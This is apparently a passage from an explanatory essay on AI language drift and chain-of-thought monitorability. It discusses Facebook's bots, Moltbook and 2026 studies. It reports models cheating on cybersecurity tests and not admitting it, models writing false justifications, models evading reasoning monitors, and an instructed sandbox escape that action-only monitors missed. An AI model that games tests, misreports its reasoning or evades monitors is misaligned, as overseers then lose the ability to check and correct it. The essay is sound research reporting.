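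Researchers tried to calm fears. Zachary Lipton, soon to be an assistant professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that the bots were statistical models like those a phone uses to transcribe speech, and "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". Lowe called the phenomenon "nothing to be concerned about" and said that agents with very limited tasks end up with very simple ways of signalling. Lewis told Snopes that letting AI systems develop their own languages was not inherently dangerous. He said that modern systems often solve problems in ways people find hard to interpret, but that they always pursue goals people gave them.

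Lipton's reply doesn't settle much, since a program can do harm without being sentient. A better argument against a plot is that these agents could only exchange messages and record how they had split the items. They also had nothing to gain from secrecy, because their scores would have been the same if someone had read every line. The one deception that Lewis and his co-authors reported, feigning interest in a worthless item, happened in plain English.

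Lewis's point about goals fits those agents but is less reassuring today, because a system can pursue the goal people gave it in ways nobody wanted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated while trying to finish the task, for example by looking up answers online or targeting systems unrelated to it.

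### Does strange wording show an intent to hide?

Drift doesn't require anybody to hide from. The small dialogue models drifted even though nobody stood to gain from keeping people in the dark.

Models also use odd language when writing for their users. Sullivan and Koller mention "Claudish", a nickname for the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models. In their example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means "Only owners can merge". The style irritates users enough that they have built translators and written instructions telling models to use a simplified technical English. The odd wording in this example probably conceals nothing, since the message only states who may merge code.

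Training can push a model towards concealment, but the result would probably not look like Alice's gibberish. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that if developers penalize certain content in a chain of thought, the model may learn to hide bad intentions instead of giving up the behaviour. Such a penalty favours text that looks acceptable to whoever is checking, and a line like Alice's would usually attract attention. Gibberish is more typical of training that places no constraint on wording.

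Researchers also worry that a model could deliberately hide messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and wrote in its safety overview that it had seen no evidence of this in the model's reasoning. The overview also assesses the model's conduct separately from its transparency. A model can behave better than an older one and still be harder to check. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but it could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when researchers instructed it to.

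In AISI's cheating tests, some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step that counted as cheating. When the researchers asked, models named their wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but whether or not they were, an investigator would have had little evidence to work with.

### Bots that asked for privacy in plain English

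Moltbook, a social network that caused a stir in early 2026, was almost the reverse of the Facebook case. It works much like Reddit, except that only AI agents can post and people can only watch. Some agents appeared to discuss wanting encrypted channels that people couldn't read. Kahn quotes a tech site's report that one AI was calling on others "to invent a secret language to avoid humans", and Musk said the world was seeing "the very early stages of the singularity".

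Unlike Bob and Alice's nonsense about balls, the Moltbook posts were in normal English and openly expressed a wish for secrecy. If the content of a message were a reliable guide to intent, Moltbook would be much more worrying than Bob and Alice.

Batra and Kahn give several ordinary explanations. The agents ran on language models trained on a great deal of science fiction, in which machines often conspire, and on Reddit, where people often ask to continue a conversation in private. The training data no doubt also included the coverage of Facebook's bots, which Batra called "an echo of an echo of an echo". Users may have prompted their agents to write some of the posts. Once one agent had written about robot consciousness, every agent that read the post was more likely to write about it too.

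Some of the evidence was also fake or commercial. A researcher looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

Kahn also points out that Facebook's agents, unlike Moltbook's, learned from their conversations. If an agent on Moltbook had hit on a useful private phrase, its parameters would not have changed to make the phrase more likely next time. Kahn adds that such models learn "only a tiny bit" through reinforcement learning. That understates how important reinforcement learning is for reasoning models, but the argument doesn't depend on this claim, because the agents weren't in training when they wrote the posts.

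Imitation can still do damage. Moltbook's agents could use software tools and act on people's computers, so an agent that carried out a plot copied from a novel would cause the same harm as one that had thought of it independently. The security firm Wiz also found an unsecured database that exposed private messages and 1.5 million API keys, the credentials that programs use to access online services. These risks existed even though people could read every post on the site. Kahn expects the language problem to return if developers build agents that keep learning while they work with one another, since such agents might well develop private ways of communicating.

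### Why developers want to read a model's reasoning

Unreadable text can be a concern even if the machine has no bad intentions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Its list of what overseers may need to detect begins with simple mistakes. Unreadable reasoning makes it harder for an engineer to find a wrong assumption and for a security team to find a plan to break the rules.

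The best-known statement of the case for concern is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. They call the readable chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

Their argument starts from how a Transformer works. For each token, information passes through a fixed stack of layers, from the first to the last. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters the stack at the first layer. A calculation with more successive steps than there are layers therefore has to pass through the text at some point. The chain of thought serves as working memory, like a sheet of paper in long division.

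A monitor reading the model's text might find a problem because the model needs to write down part of its reasoning on hard tasks and may do so out of habit on easier ones. If the task was too hard to do without writing, a clean chain of thought is some evidence that nothing is wrong, although the text could still leave out the incriminating part. It is much weaker evidence if the model could have done the task without writing.

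In practice, reading models' reasoning has often worked. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman illustrate the stakes with a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

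The opportunity is fragile because a model that needs to use tokens as working memory could still give them meanings that nobody else knows. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't do this, because they learned from human text and tend to keep using words as people do. But they worry that much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could weaken this habit. One of the two studies they cite for this risk is the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, in which small networks wrote "camping camping", so the case for concern about the largest models rests partly on evidence from toy games.

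### Illegible, unwritten or misleading

According to Davies and Bearman, monitoring a model's reasoning requires five conditions. The reasoning has to exist as text and be necessary for complex work, people have to be able to read it, it has to reflect what the model actually computed, the monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and the text has to give the monitor information it couldn't get from the actions alone. Language drift threatens readability, but the other conditions can fail even when the English is perfect. Google DeepMind, for instance, has said that monitoring its Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", even though the model's chain of thought remains legible and informative.

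The table sets out three problems that are easy to confuse.

| Problem | What a reader sees | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The words make no sense | "Ear illusions" | Reading the text |
| The model didn't write the reasoning down | A short text, or none | Testing what the model can do without writing |
| Familiar words have changed their meaning | Ordinary English | Comparing the words with what the model does next |

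A change of meaning may be the hardest kind of drift to notice. In the caption game, "Mike has a hat" was true and grammatical, but the listener got information from it that people couldn't. Suppose a programming model started using "fix the test" for any step that makes a failing test go away, including deleting it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would find only an ordinary programming phrase. Nobody has shown that a leading model has drifted in this way on anything that matters for safety. The closest evidence is Sullivan and Koller's small model, which wrote "the cost of the dog" to refer to the cost of grooming the dog.

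There is more evidence for a related problem, in which a model uses words with their usual meaning but misstates how it reached its decision. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the researchers then rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. The 25% and 39% figures may exaggerate the problem, because a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations were faithful by other measures.

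A plausible explanation can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra breaking the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't said how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor did worse, and models from the same family may have the same blind spots. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that they missed from actions alone. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

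### What tests found in 2026

The clearest change in 2026 concerns reasoning that models don't write down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November paper by OpenAI's Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), examined two indirect signs of trouble. One is how well a model can solve problems without a chain of thought, and the other is how well it can control what its chain of thought contains when asked to.

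Researchers have found that a model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning if its original training has made it better at predicting text, as measured by lower perplexity. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. These models are harder to monitor because they need to write less, not because their language has drifted.

Architecture matters because Korbak and colleagues' argument depends on information being able to return to a model's earlier layers only through the text it writes. A network that can run its internal results through the same layers again doesn't have this limit. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before each token. More of the reasoning may then happen between tokens, where the chain of thought doesn't show it. Davies and Bearman are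 more cautious, and note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed press reports of such a design in GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence on how well models can control their chains of thought has shifted quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at it, and that in the openly available models it examined, control declined with more training after the initial stage. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. They call both of their measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The ability to alter a chain of thought doesn't prove an intent to deceive. The Russian business site Инк reports that in separate tests, the models with more control were no better at getting past monitors.

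On 2 December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did not need to write out any working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, although this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

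In another test, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so its undetected escapes amount to

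(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16,

or about 16% of all runs. It was also a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The result has little to do with strange language, but it bears on how much the loss of readable reasoning would cost. If monitors that see only actions are missing more, developers have more need of the reasoning at a time when it may be telling them less.

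### Can odd wording be a useful warning?

If models have to drift from readable language, it may be better for them to do it conspicuously, because people can then notice it. Anyone can see that "balls have zero to me to me to me" isn't normal English. Facebook's researchers noticed such lines in their own agents' output, and METR's evaluators noticed "marinade" in GPT-5's reasoning. Readers get no such cue when a model doesn't write its reasoning down or uses a familiar word with a new meaning.

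Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score, which rates how easily a person can follow a model's reasoning. An earlier version of their proposal measured the share of tokens that belonged to a human language. Like DeepSeek's language reward, that measure would have missed Alice's lines, and the new version uses a standard set of rating criteria instead. Regular scores could show a decline too gradual to notice from one model to the next.

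As an alarm for individual cases, odd wording is much less useful. Suppose that one chain of thought in 1,000 accompanies serious misconduct, and that strange words appear in 5% of harmless chains and 10% of harmful ones. The share of strange chains that are harmful is then

(0.001 × 0.10) / (0.001 × 0.10 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.002,

or about one in 500. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. If harmless habits cause most of the strange wording, people who investigate it will mostly find harmless habits, and may stop looking.

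Removing the strange words without asking what caused them would also be a mistake. Korbak and colleagues note that training a model to reason in a particular style could make the text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. A developer who rewarded normal-looking English could end up with text that reads well but no longer reflects the reasoning behind the answer. Korbak and colleagues don't argue for preserving the chain of thought in every case, because some such training might still be worthwhile if it led models to reason more safely.

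### Can developers get the check back?

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), the most hopeful of the recent papers, describes a training method that aims to keep information about a model's output in its chain of thought. The method doesn't use labels for good and bad behaviour or feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. It also made the behaviour of undegraded models easier for monitors to predict on three safety benchmarks. These results are evidence that the reasoning of at least some models can become more informative without the loss of useful capabilities, though they don't refute Sullivan and Koller's theorem about drift and reward.

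Researchers can also look for evidence outside the text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested ways to detect whether a model's answer relied on a hint it had been given. The most consistent method was to examine the network's internal activity as it produced the answer. This worked whether the model had reasoned in words or internally, where no one could read the reasoning. But detecting a known hint is much easier than finding out what a model is planning when nobody knows what to look for.

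Another option is to have a second model read the first model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests studying whether AI monitors can understand reasoning that people can't. Sullivan and Koller doubt that this will always work. If language drifts differently in separate training runs, even a monitor trained on the same data might not understand the model it is checking.

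Developers could also choose models that are easier to read. Инк notes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same result, which is expensive at millions of requests. A firm that accepts this cost may fall behind one that doesn't. After GPT-6 Astra's release, researchers who had signed the 2025 position paper argued publicly with each other about whether OpenAI was abandoning the paper's recommendations. TNW (2026) quotes one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

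Davies and Bearman hope that regular disclosure would reassure each company that its competitors were also protecting readable reasoning. They examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that no company covered all five of their indicators, although each indicator had been reported by at least one. They concede that disclosure may not be enough. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models, and released it anyway.
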